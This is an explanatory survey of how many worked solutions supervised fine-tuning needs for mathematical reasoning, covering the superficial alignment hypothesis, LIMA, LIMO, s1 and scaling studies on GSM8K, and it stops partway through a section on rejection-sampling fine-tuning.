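# Scaling supervised fine-tuning data for mathematical and multi-step reasoning

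## Reasoning examples as training data, and the claim that fine-tuning adds little

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a large language model by training it on example prompts paired with responses. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into a chat assistant, a translator or a solver of mathematical problems. For mathematics and other multi-step reasoning tasks, the examples are problems with worked solutions, and researchers disagree about how many a model needs. Some hold that about a thousand well-chosen solutions are enough, because the model already has the underlying ability and only has to be shown how to use it. Others have found that scores keep rising as the number of solutions grows into the thousands and beyond, and conclude that the examples teach the model more than a style of answering.

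### How a model learns from worked solutions

A language model learns in two stages. In pretraining, it processes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) of general text and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training is everything that follows, usually beginning with SFT and often continuing with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones. A model post-trained to follow requests is called an instruction-tuned model, and many reasoning studies start from one. In *s1*, for example, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 32 billion parameters.

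SFT keeps the next-token objective of pretraining and applies it to the response. For a prompt x and a response made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, training minimises the loss

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p_θ is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to the next token of the given response. The prompt serves as context, and its own tokens add no term to the sum. Muennighoff and colleagues followed this practice and computed no loss on the questions; Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had earlier taken the loss over all tokens. Either way, the loss contains no test of correctness. It rewards the imitation of a wrong step exactly as much as the imitation of a right one, and it gives a token of layout the same weight as a token of arithmetic. A falling loss therefore cannot tell a researcher which of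 the two the model has picked up.

Worked solutions come in two main kinds. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a typical school problem: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sold in the two months together. A short solution takes a few steps and shows no checking:

> In May Natalia sold 48 / 2 = 24 clips. In April and May together she sold 48 + 24 = 72 clips. The answer is 72.

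A long reasoning trace for the same problem could begin like this:

> April is 48 clips and May is half of that, so 24. Wait, the problem gives 48 friends, not 48 clips. Did each friend buy one clip? There is no other number to use, so one clip per friend is the natural reading. Then the total is 48 + 24 = 72. Let me check this another way. May adds half of April, so the total is one and a half times 48, which is 72 again. …

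On harder problems, a reasoning trace runs to thousands of tokens and includes abandoned approaches and corrected mistakes. Muennighoff and colleagues used a thousand examples containing 4.7 million tokens, or about 4,700 each. They obtained the traces from a Google reasoning model. Fine-tuning a student model on solutions written by a stronger or specialised teacher model is known as distillation.

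The written steps improve accuracy even when they are short. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on school math problems, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they trained it to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2%.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known argument that fine-tuning adds little comes from work on chat assistants, not mathematics. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (here, post-training) teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The paper concluded that, if this is right, one could "sufficiently tune a pretrained language model with a rather small set of examples".

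The LIMA team fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, on 1,000 prompts and responses totaling roughly 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction. The team wrote most of the rest in the even tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared the model's responses to 300 test prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's response to be at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003. LIMA also tended to win against a copy of LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The results followed much the same pattern when GPT-4 was the judge.

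*LIMA* reports two further experiments on the quantity of fine-tuning data. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA model on sets of Stack Exchange answers up to 16 times as large as the smallest, and ChatGPT's grades for helpfulness stayed flat. They also added 30 multi-turn conversations to the original thousand examples, which raised the share of excellent replies in live dialogue from 45.2% to 76.1%. They argued that such a large change from 30 examples means the model could already converse before it was trained on them.

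Later authors applied the idea to reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining already exposes a model to a lot of reasoning, so fine-tuning on a thousand examples "just activates" the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the ability as "latent in pretrained weights", and *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it a dominant view that SFT mostly brings out existing capabilities.

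The hypothesis bundles together several things that could be true or false separately. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, divide it into three:

- The knowledge claim: a model's knowledge comes from pretraining.
- The style claim: post-training teaches style and format, not new abilities.
- The saturation claim: a small number of examples is enough to bring performance on a task to its ceiling.

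This claim is somewhat stronger than the original. Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", and tuning a model "sufficiently" does not require saturating its performance. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to such loose wording and offers a formal definition based on the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to a task.

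A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, argues that the hypothesis's vagueness does not matter, since a false corollary would refute it whatever its exact meaning. This is valid only if the corollary follows from the hypothesis, which requires the added premise that bringing out an existing ability takes few examples. Without that premise, someone could accept the knowledge claim and the style claim and still expect the score to keep rising well beyond the first few examples, because a model might need many before it uses an ability reliably.

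For mathematics, the more serious objection in the same post is that *LIMA* reported no benchmark tests. Preference between two responses is a reasonable measure of a chat assistant but a poor measure of whether a sum is right. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the base model Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems, then gave both the same mathematics test. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of the answers right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But GPT-4o, judging with the prompt from *LIMA*, preferred the LIMA copy's responses on 84.4% of the problems and the mathematics copy's on 0.24%. The preference results in *LIMA* are therefore good evidence about conversational style but almost none about multi-step reasoning.

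### Benchmarks, pass@1 and pass@k

Studies of reasoning rely instead on problems whose answers a program can check. Four sets recur throughout the literature:

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 school word problems, some 7,500 of them for training, which take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and end in a number.
- MATH500 has 500 competition problems of varying difficulty, and the answer is a number or a mathematical expression.
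- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999; the 2024 edition has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the score by more than three points.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at doctoral level, with four options each and therefore, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes, a 25% score for random guessing.

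The usual score on these sets is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it without undue noise, a researcher generates n attempts per problem, with n at least as large as k, counts the number c that are correct, and applies the estimator from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021):

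pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n all fail. With 10 attempts of which 2 are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Using the observed 20% success rate to calculate 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ gives only 67%, and this simpler method underestimates pass@5 on average. The benchmark score is the mean pass@k over all problems.

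Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use pass@k at large k to measure which problems a model can solve at all. They found that base models often produce badly formatted or senseless text when the prompt contains no examples, yet solve many hard problems at least once in 128 or 1,024 attempts. Lucky guesses could inflate these scores. Blind guessing would reach 99% on GPQA Diamond at 16 attempts, and about 23% on AIME at 256, even though AIME has a thousand possible answers. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. Of the 25 rarely solved GSM8K problems that a base model had answered correctly, 24 had at least one sound solution.

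A model's score for one attempt (pass@1) can rise while its score for several attempts (pass@k) falls. When Cobbe and colleagues trained their 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 100 epochs (full passes over the training set), pass@1 kept improving, but pass@100 peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped. The model had become more reliable on some problems, but its attempts varied less.

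### What a rising curve can show

Most of the evidence in this dispute consists of curves that plot score against number of training examples. These curves most directly test the claim that gains saturate quickly. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on growing portions of GSM8K, and accuracy was still rising near the full training set. That refutes quick saturation for those models, that task and that kind of solution. A flat curve is harder to interpret. The model may have nothing more to gain, but the test may also be too easy or have too few problems to detect a gain, or the added examples may resemble the old ones. Zhou and colleagues interpret their flat curve as a sign that adding examples does little unless the prompts also become more varied.

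A rising curve does much less to settle the style claim. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem in 10 of 100 attempts, and in 60 of 100 after fine-tuning. Pass@1 on that problem has risen from 10% to 60%, but the base model could already solve it some of the time. The extra examples may have taught a new skill or made an existing one more reliable, and the curve looks the same in both cases.

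Layout alone can also have a large effect on a score. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter base model on eight three-line examples, all containing false sums such as 655 + 115 = 26, and then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The model solved 69.30% of the test problems within two attempts, against 35.00% for reinforcement learning without prior SFT. The examples taught the model the form of an answer, since false sums cannot have taught it arithmetic, and the rest of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

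Measuring pass@k alongside pass@1 helps distinguish greater reliability from a wider range of problems a model can solve, but it doesn't show why that range widens. Yue and colleagues report that distillation can widen it, and they credit new reasoning patterns from the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) instead attributes the gain to new knowledge in the teacher's solutions.

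A curve on GSM8K tells us almost nothing about the knowledge claim, since the problems require little knowledge beyond arithmetic. Testing the claim requires facts that cannot have been in the pretraining data. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after Llama-3 8B's pretraining cutoff and fine-tuned the model on them. Its accuracy on two-step questions about the events rose from 12% to 37%. Fine-tuning can evidently add some knowledge, which contradicts the claim that all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. But 100 news events are too few to be more than weak evidence against the claim that it comes "almost entirely" from pretraining.

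### Why the answer matters to developers

The dispute affects how developers spend money. If a thousand examples are enough for mathematics, developers should put their effort into choosing or writing them well, which Zhou and colleagues found laborious and hard to scale up. If scores keep rising with more examples, they do better to collect solutions in bulk, most cheaply from a teacher model, and pay for the longer training.

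Whether fine-tuning teaches a model to reason or draws out an ability it already had also affects what a developer can find out about the model before anyone fine-tunes it. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 26.7% of the AIME 2024 problems as released, and 50.0% after Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 reasoning traces, which took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. If the model already had the ability, the first score understated it by nearly half, and a developer could have found the rest through repeated sampling or a brief trial of fine-tuning. If the model learned the ability from the traces, no test of the original model would have revealed it, and what the model can later do depends on the solutions other people train it on.

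## The view that a few hundred examples are enough

*LIMA* produced a capable chat assistant from a thousand examples, but it did not test whether so few were enough for hard mathematics. In early 2025 two teams reported that they were. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 800 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces, which raised the share of AIME 2024 problems it solved from one in six to well over half. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 examples chosen from a pool of 59,000, and it scored nearly as well as when trained on the whole pool. Both teams link their results to *LIMA*, and together they make the best case that a small set is enough for reasoning too.

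### The less-is-more hypothesis

Ye and colleagues argue against two assumptions that they find in earlier work: that a model needs tens or hundreds of thousands of worked solutions to learn complex reasoning, and that SFT mostly makes it memorise them. Their alternative, the LIMO hypothesis, is that sophisticated reasoning can emerge from very few demonstrations when two conditions hold:

- The knowledge condition: pretraining has already stored in the model the knowledge that the problems require.
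- The demonstration condition: the examples break hard problems into detailed, explicit steps, and so show the model how to use its knowledge at length.

The length of a reasoning trace matters because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. A model that answers in 200 tokens has little room to try an approach, find it wrong and try another. Ye and colleagues call the extra room in a long trace a "cognitive workspace", where the model can use what it learned in pretraining.

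"LIMO: Less Is More for Reasoning" gives two reasons why nobody had seen the effect earlier. First, developers now put far more mathematics into pretraining. By the paper's count, Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning, while Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total. Second, researchers had only recently found that models reason much better when they write long solutions. On this account, an older model would gain little from the same 800 examples.

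The LIMO hypothesis is easier to test than the superficial alignment hypothesis because it predicts when a small set should fail. A model with weak pretraining should gain little, and so should a strong model trained on poor demonstrations. Ye and colleagues also make the bolder claim that the number of examples a model needs depends on its pretraining and the quality of the demonstrations, not on how complex the task is.

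### How the teams chose their examples

Neither team took its examples at random. In the published version of *LIMO*, Ye and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They gathered tens of millions of problems from public datasets, AIME contests before 2024, and Chinese school and university exercises.
2. They gave a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, four attempts at each problem and discarded every problem it solved.
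3. They gave a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 32 attempts at each of the rest and kept only the problems it solved one, two or three times. This left 2,125.
4. They compared word sequences in these problems with the test problems and found no overlap.
5. They collected several solutions to each problem from three reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, the distilled model from step 3, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.
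6. They scored the solutions, kept the best one for each problem, and took the 800 problems whose best solutions scored highest.

The score in the last step is a weighted sum of four measures. Length counts for 30%, checking words such as "verify" for 20%, tentative words such as "perhaps" for 25%, and connectives such as "therefore" for 25%. The word counts are relative to the length of the text. Ye and colleagues chose these measures after reading many solutions and noting what the good ones had in common. The formula measures only how a solution is written, so a solution that announces a check without doing it would score as well as one that finds an error.

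Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. More than half came from NuminaMath, a public collection of competition problems, and most of the rest from olympiads and standardised tests. They added 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying examinations in probability and 23 brain-teasers from job interviews at trading firms. A Google model, Gemini Flash Thinking, wrote a reasoning trace for every question. The team then applied three filters:

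- Quality: they removed questions on which the Gemini interface had failed and examples with formatting faults, which left 51,581.
- Difficulty: they removed every question that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could solve, which left 24,496.
- Diversity: they had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort the questions by subject, drew a subject at random, and then drew a question from it with a strong preference for long traces. They repeated the draw until they had 1,000 examples from about 50 subjects.

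The last filter ranked the questions in each subject by trace length and halved the chance of selection with each step down the ranking, so it usually picked one of the few longest. The thousand examples also include 384 that the team admitted without the later filters because it trusted their sources. These were correctly solved questions from past AIME contests and GPQA, and long, correct solutions from the MATH dataset.

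Ye and colleagues list the accuracy of the solution among their criteria, but Muennighoff and colleagues allowed wrong solutions because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning. When they had Claude grade their final set, it judged only 53.6% of the solutions correct. That nearly half may be wrong supports the view that the examples work mainly by showing the model a way of proceeding, rather than by teaching it correct mathematical content.

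Both small sets also took a lot of work to build. Ye and colleagues ran a 32-billion-parameter model 32 times on every problem that survived the first filter. Muennighoff and colleagues had to collect all 59,029 traces before they could discard 58,000 of them, because trace length was one of their selection criteria. A small set of this kind saves much more work in training than in data collection.

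### LIMO's scores against larger training sets

*LIMO* has two versions with different data and scores, and later papers cite both. The project's code page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), dates the second dataset and model to 30 July 2025, three weeks after the Conference on Language Modeling accepted the paper. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 16.5% on AIME 2024 and 79.4% on MATH500 in the team's tests.

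| | First version (February 2025) | Published version (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 817 | 800 |
| AIME 2024 | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| MATH500 | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| AIME 2024, same training from Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | 10.0% | 9.2% |

The newer set is slightly smaller, but the model trained on it scores six points higher on AIME, which is consistent with the claim that the choice of examples matters more than their number.

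To compare the set with larger ones, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned other copies of the same starting model on two public datasets. OpenThoughts-114k has 114,000 examples in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. NuminaMath-100k is a random sample of 100,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The published version reports these results, with the average taken over ten tests:

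| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model as released) | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath-100k | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% | 25.8% | 32.3% |
| OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% | 42.9% | 58.3% |
| LIMO | 800 | 63.3% | 95.6% | 70.7% | 78.1% |

For comparison, o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, averaged 61.1%.

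The paper's abstract reports an absolute improvement of 45.8 points for LIMO. That figure compares LIMO with a copy of the same starting model trained on NuminaMath. The training made that copy much worse than the starting model, and on GPQA it did about as well as random guessing. LIMO's improvement over the starting model is 28.2 points. NuminaMath is also a weak comparison because its solutions are short while LIMO's are long reasoning traces, so the two datasets differ in much more than their number of examples.

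OpenThoughts is a fairer comparison because it also contains long traces, but training on its 114,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 yielded only 80.6% on MATH500, barely more than the model scored without fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues think its problems were probably too unfocused. However, Muennighoff and colleagues list another 32-billion-parameter model, Bespoke-32B, which trained on 17,000 examples with traces from the same teacher and scored 93.0% on MATH500 and 63.3% on AIME 2024. This makes the low OpenThoughts score hard to explain, and something may have gone wrong in training or scoring the model trained on OpenThoughts. The Bespoke result suggests that a well-trained model with 17,000 traces does about as well on AIME 2024 as LIMO does with 800, which would still be a good result for the small set, though a much less dramatic one.

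Ye and colleagues also tested whether the gains carried over to unfamiliar material. On the seven of ten tests that fall outside what they regard as the training domain, the average rose from 48.4% to 75.1%. Four of the seven consist of problems in Chinese, including the 2024 national high-school league, where the score rose from 27.3% to 84.2%, and the 2024 college entrance examination, where it rose from 72.1% to 91.1%. The candidates for the training set included Chinese exercises, so the language may not have been entirely new to the model. GPQA, which covers doctoral-level science, is a better test of transfer, and the model gained 22.7 points on it after training only on mathematics. Eight hundred mathematics problems can hardly have taught the model chemistry, so it must have become better at using chemistry it already knew, as the knowledge condition would lead one to expect.

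### A thousand selected examples against the full pool

Muennighoff and colleagues compared their thousand examples with the whole pool of 59,000, which is a cleaner test of quantity because the teacher and the style of solution stay the same. Fine-tuning took 394 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours on the full pool and 7 on the selected thousand. On AIME 2024, the model trained on the full pool scored 53.3% and the one trained on the thousand scored 50.0%, a difference of one problem. Their scores were 92.8% and 93.0% on MATH500, and 58.1% and 57.6% on GPQA Diamond. AIME has so few problems that the true difference could be large in either direction, but the additional 58,000 examples made little difference to the scores on any of the three tests.

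The team then drew other sets of a thousand from the same material to see which of its criteria mattered:

- A random thousand scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, 90.6% on MATH500 and 52.0% on GPQA Diamond.
- A thousand spread evenly over subjects, without regard to difficulty, scored 26.7%, 91.2% and 54.6%.
- The thousand with the longest traces did best of all on GPQA Diamond, with 59.6%, but fell behind the selected set on AIME 2024 and on MATH500, where it scored 90.4%.

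Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that the three criteria have to work together. The size of the penalty for ignoring them depends heavily on the test. On MATH500 even the random thousand brought most of the available gain, since the starting model scored 84.0% and no set took it above 93.0%. On AIME 2024 the evenly spread thousand left the model exactly where it had started, at 26.7%. (Ye and colleagues had measured 16.5% for the same model under different test settings.)

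These figures also show that more data helped when the examples were not selected. Going from a random thousand examples to the full pool raised the AIME 2024 score from 36.7% to 53.3% and the GPQA Diamond score from 52.0% to 58.1%. The experiment therefore supports the view that careful selection can replace a much larger set, but not that any thousand examples will do.

### What a good demonstration contains

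Both teams varied the examples while holding their number fixed, which tests the demonstration condition directly.

Ye and colleagues took 500 problems with several correct solutions each, sorted the solutions into five levels with their scoring formula, and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each level. Scores on AIME 2024 and MATH500 fell steadily from the best level to the worst, but it's less clear what the levels measure. In a similar test in the first version of the paper, models trained on the two lowest levels wrote answers averaging 230 and 445 tokens, while those trained on the three highest averaged between about 4,700 and 5,300. Much of that comparison was therefore between short solutions and long traces. The formula in the published version still gives length the largest single weight, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of clarity from the effect of length.

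The difficulty of the problems also mattered. Ye and colleagues built three sets of 500 problems: easy ones from the MATH dataset, harder ones from the same dataset, and past AIME problems. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions. The choice of problems alone made a difference of 16 points on AIME 2024, where the model trained on the AIME set scored 51.5%. Some of this may come from familiarity with the contest, since past AIME problems resemble the test in kind as well as difficulty. But the same model also scored 91.2% on MATH500 without having seen any MATH problems in fine-tuning. If Ye and colleagues measured the 16 points from the easiest set, as they seem to have done, then 500 easy problems with long traces had already raised the model's AIME score to about 35%, twice its original score. This again suggests that much of the improvement comes from the traces themselves, whatever the problems.

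A smaller experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues tested the effect of incomplete demonstrations. They compared training on complete examples with training on examples limited to 4,096 tokens, which cut off 74% of them before the end. The model trained on truncated examples scored 30.0% on AIME 2024 and used 20,721 tokens of reasoning per problem, while the model trained on complete examples scored 50.0% and used 6,984. The truncated examples seldom reached the point where reasoning stops and the answer begins, and the model trained on them did not reliably learn to stop. Scores on MATH500 hardly changed, at 90.0% with truncated examples and 91.0% with complete ones, apparently because the model could still arrive at an answer on easier problems.

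The most informative variation concerns the teacher. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues took the same 1,000 questions, replaced the Gemini traces with new ones from DeepSeek-R1, and repeated the training. They call the new model s1.1. Without any intervention at test time, the two models compare as follows:

| | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
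| s1 (Gemini traces) | 92.6% | 56.6% | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| s1.1 (DeepSeek-R1 traces) | 94.4% | 60.6% | 56.7% | 50.0% |

On AIME 2025, which took place after the team had built its set, the score nearly doubled when solutions from DeepSeek-R1 replaced the old ones for the same questions. Claude judged 63.0% of the new solutions correct, compared with 53.6% of the old ones, which could account for part of the gain, but traces from Claude 3.7, another strong model, gave worse results than those from DeepSeek-R1. The first version of LIMO, with 817 examples, scored 44.6% on the same contest.

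A supporter of the LIMO hypothesis can take s1.1 as confirmation, since better demonstrations elicited better performance from the same model. But the result makes it harder to argue that pretraining supplied everything and the thousand examples only activated it. If that were true, one would expect any competent set of long traces to have roughly the same effect, but traces from two competent teachers produced scores of 26.7% and 50.0%.

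### Budget forcing

The best-known scores of s1 come partly from budget forcing, a method separate from the training data that Muennighoff and colleagues use to control how long the model reasons. The model normally writes a special marker when it has finished reasoning. To shorten its reasoning, the researchers insert that marker once the model has used a set number of tokens, so it has to answer with the best it has. To lengthen it, they suppress the marker and add the word "Wait" instead, and the model continues reasoning, often rechecking its work. In the paper's example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After the inserted "Wait", it rereads the question, recounts and gets three.

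The published figures allow a fairly clean separation of the two effects:

| | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as released | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| With budget forcing as well | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Fine-tuning accounts for seven of the nine additional AIME problems solved, and budget forcing for the other two. On MATH500, nearly all of the gain comes from fine-tuning. The abstract's claim that s1 exceeds o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics depends on budget forcing, and the 27% is a relative difference (56.7% against 44.6%). With fine-tuning alone, s1 leads o1-preview by 5.4 points on AIME 2024.

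The benefit of forcing the model to continue levelled off after six insertions, and suppressing the marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops. The choice of word seems to matter a little. Inserting "Wait" twice raised the AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 53.3%, a difference of one problem, whereas "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no word at all left it at 50.0%. For s1.1, inserting "Wait" once or twice left both AIME scores unchanged but added one point on MATH500 and up to three on GPQA Diamond.

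Budget forcing also matters little to the comparison between the thousand selected examples and the full pool. The researchers used it there only to limit every model to about 30,000 tokens, so that a model stuck in a loop would still give an answer.

### The importance of the starting model

To test the knowledge condition, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but Alibaba pretrained the newer model on better data, especially in mathematics and programming. In the published version, the older model scored 9.2% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning and the newer one 63.3%. On MATH500 the scores were 65.2% and 95.6%. The examples added 47 points to the newer model's AIME 2024 score but at most 9 to the older model's, even if it had started from zero.

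This is the strongest single result for the LIMO hypothesis. Both models were trained on the same examples, so the gap in their results must come from differences that already existed between them. Some of those differences may come from post-training rather than pretraining, because Alibaba had post-trained the two models differently. But the result rules out the idea that 800 solutions contain enough mathematics by themselves to make a model good at competition problems.

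Model size made a similar difference. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five Qwen2.5 models on the same 800 examples, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 2.5% for the model with 3 billion parameters to 63.3% for the one with 32 billion and 68.3% for the one with 72 billion. On MATH500, the 32-billion and 72-billion models scored about the same, at 95.6% and 94.8%. The claim that a few hundred examples are enough therefore applies to large, recent models with a lot of mathematics in their pretraining, a condition that Ye and colleagues state in the paper but leave out of its title.

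The knowledge condition fits well with the view of Muennighoff and colleagues that fine-tuning activates an existing ability. They had the original Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct attempt each AIME problem up to 64 times and took its most frequent answer, but the score stayed below that of s1. So if the original model had the ability, majority voting did not bring it out. However, voting only succeeds where the right answer is the most common one. The original model might have solved many of the remaining problems in a few of its 64 attempts, as the activation account would predict. Pass@64 would have measured this.

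### How few are enough

Ye and colleagues also tested when more examples stop helping. They ranked the 2,125 problems in their pool by the quality of each problem's best solution and fine-tuned on the top 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000.

With 400 examples, half of the published set, the model reached 57.5% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH500, matching the first version of LIMO, which used 817 examples. Going from 800 to 1,200 examples raised the AIME 2024 score by 0.9 points and lowered the MATH500 score by 0.2. Ye and colleagues describe this as an early plateau.

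The rest of the curve does not fit that description very well. With 2,000 examples the model reached 69.6% on AIME 2024, 6.3 points higher than with 800 and 12.1 higher than with 400, even though the team had ranked the added examples as worse than those already in the set. The MATH500 score stayed flat at 95.8%, but a model that already solves 95% of a test has little room to improve on it. The first 400 examples brought most of the improvement, 41 points on AIME 2024, and later examples added much less each. These results show diminishing returns, but they don't show that the returns had ended, especially as the pool of examples ran out just above 2,000.

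Muennighoff and colleagues are more cautious about what a small set can achieve. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model the same size as s1, on 800,000 examples using SFT alone. Muennighoff and colleagues report that it scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, well above s1 with or without budget forcing, and call it "an open question" whether 1,000 examples could match that result.

An appendix compares their follow-up, s1.1, with the DeepSeek model. The two score almost the same on MATH500 (94.4% and 94.3%), GPQA Diamond (60.6% and 62.1%) and AIME 2025 (50.0% and 49.6%). On AIME 2024, s1.1 scores 56.7%, and the appendix gives the DeepSeek model 58.3%, but the main text gives it 72.6%. By the appendix figures, a thousand traces from DeepSeek-R1 do almost as well as 800,000 examples. If the main text's figure is right, they fall 16 points short on AIME 2024, the hardest test for which the paper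 gives both numbers.

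## The view that more examples keep teaching: evidence from short worked solutions

The case that a few hundred examples are enough comes from long reasoning traces, contest problems and large models pretrained on a great deal of mathematics. The evidence that scores keep rising with more examples is older and comes from short solutions, mostly to school problems, and the open models of 2023 and 2024. Those models are outdated, but the results still matter because the researchers varied the number of examples over a wider range than the LIMO and s1 teams did, and tested on GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, whereas AIME has 30.

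### A fixed gain for each doubling

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned seven of Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA-2 base models on the GSM8K training set and on random fractions of it, down to one thirty-second. For comparison, they took scores for the same models with eight worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. Three of the models show the range of results on the GSM8K test:

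| Training examples (approximate) | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 33B | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, eight examples in the prompt | 11.0% | 35.6% | 56.8% |
| 234 | 9.5% | 25.3% | 27.4% |
| 467 | 14.3% | 29.2% | 52.8% |
| 934 | 17.9% | 39.3% | 57.8% |
| 1,868 | 22.7% | 44.6% | 57.8% |
| 3,737 | 30.9% | 50.8% | 61.0% |
| 7,473 (full set) | 35.9% | 54.6% | 63.2% |

Yuan and colleagues call this pattern log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the data adds about the same number of points. In symbols,

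P = α + β log₂ D

where P is the accuracy, D the number of examples and β the gain per doubling. Over the last three doublings in the table, β averages 6.0 points for LLaMA 7B, 5.1 for LLaMA 33B and 1.8 for LLaMA-2 70B. The smallest model gained 5.0 points from the final doubling, slightly more than from the first of the three, so its curve had not flattened when the training set ran out.

In 2023, mainly weaker models made steep gains from additional data. The strongest model, LLaMA-2 70B, reached 57.8% with about 900 examples, and eight times as many added only 5.4 points. Before fine-tuning, it had already scored 56.8% with eight examples in the prompt, higher than after fine-tuning on 467 examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that better models learned more reasoning in pretraining and so gain less from the solutions, and they conclude that the most important step is to pretrain a better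 model. This fits the knowledge condition of the LIMO hypothesis fairly well.

A larger set also means more training steps per epoch, which could explain the improvement. To control for this, Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment with more epochs on the smaller sets, so that every run had the same number of steps. LLaMA 7B scored 29.0% after six epochs on half the training set and 35.9% after three epochs on all of it, so additional problems raised the score about seven points more than additional passes over the old ones. The table gives the better result of the two versions for each fraction, which if anything favors the small sets.

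### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

New school problems are hard to write, but a model can write new solutions to old ones. Yuan and colleagues used this to enlarge the training set without any human work, in a procedure they call rejection-sampling fine-tuning:

1. They fine-tuned a base model on GSM8K in the ordinary way.
2. They had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, with enough randomness for the solutions to differ.
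3. They discarded every solution with a wrong final answer or a false calculation.
4. Where several solutions to a problem contained the same equations in the same order, they kept one.
5. They added the remaining solutions to the original set and fine-tuned the base model afresh on everything.

In one GSM8K problem, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour, and the solver must find how much she earns. Each of these methods counts as a distinct solution path: finding her pay per minute (12/60 = 0.2) and multiplying it by 50, finding the fraction of an hour she worked (50/60) and multiplying it by 12, or writing the single equation 12 × 50/60 = 10.

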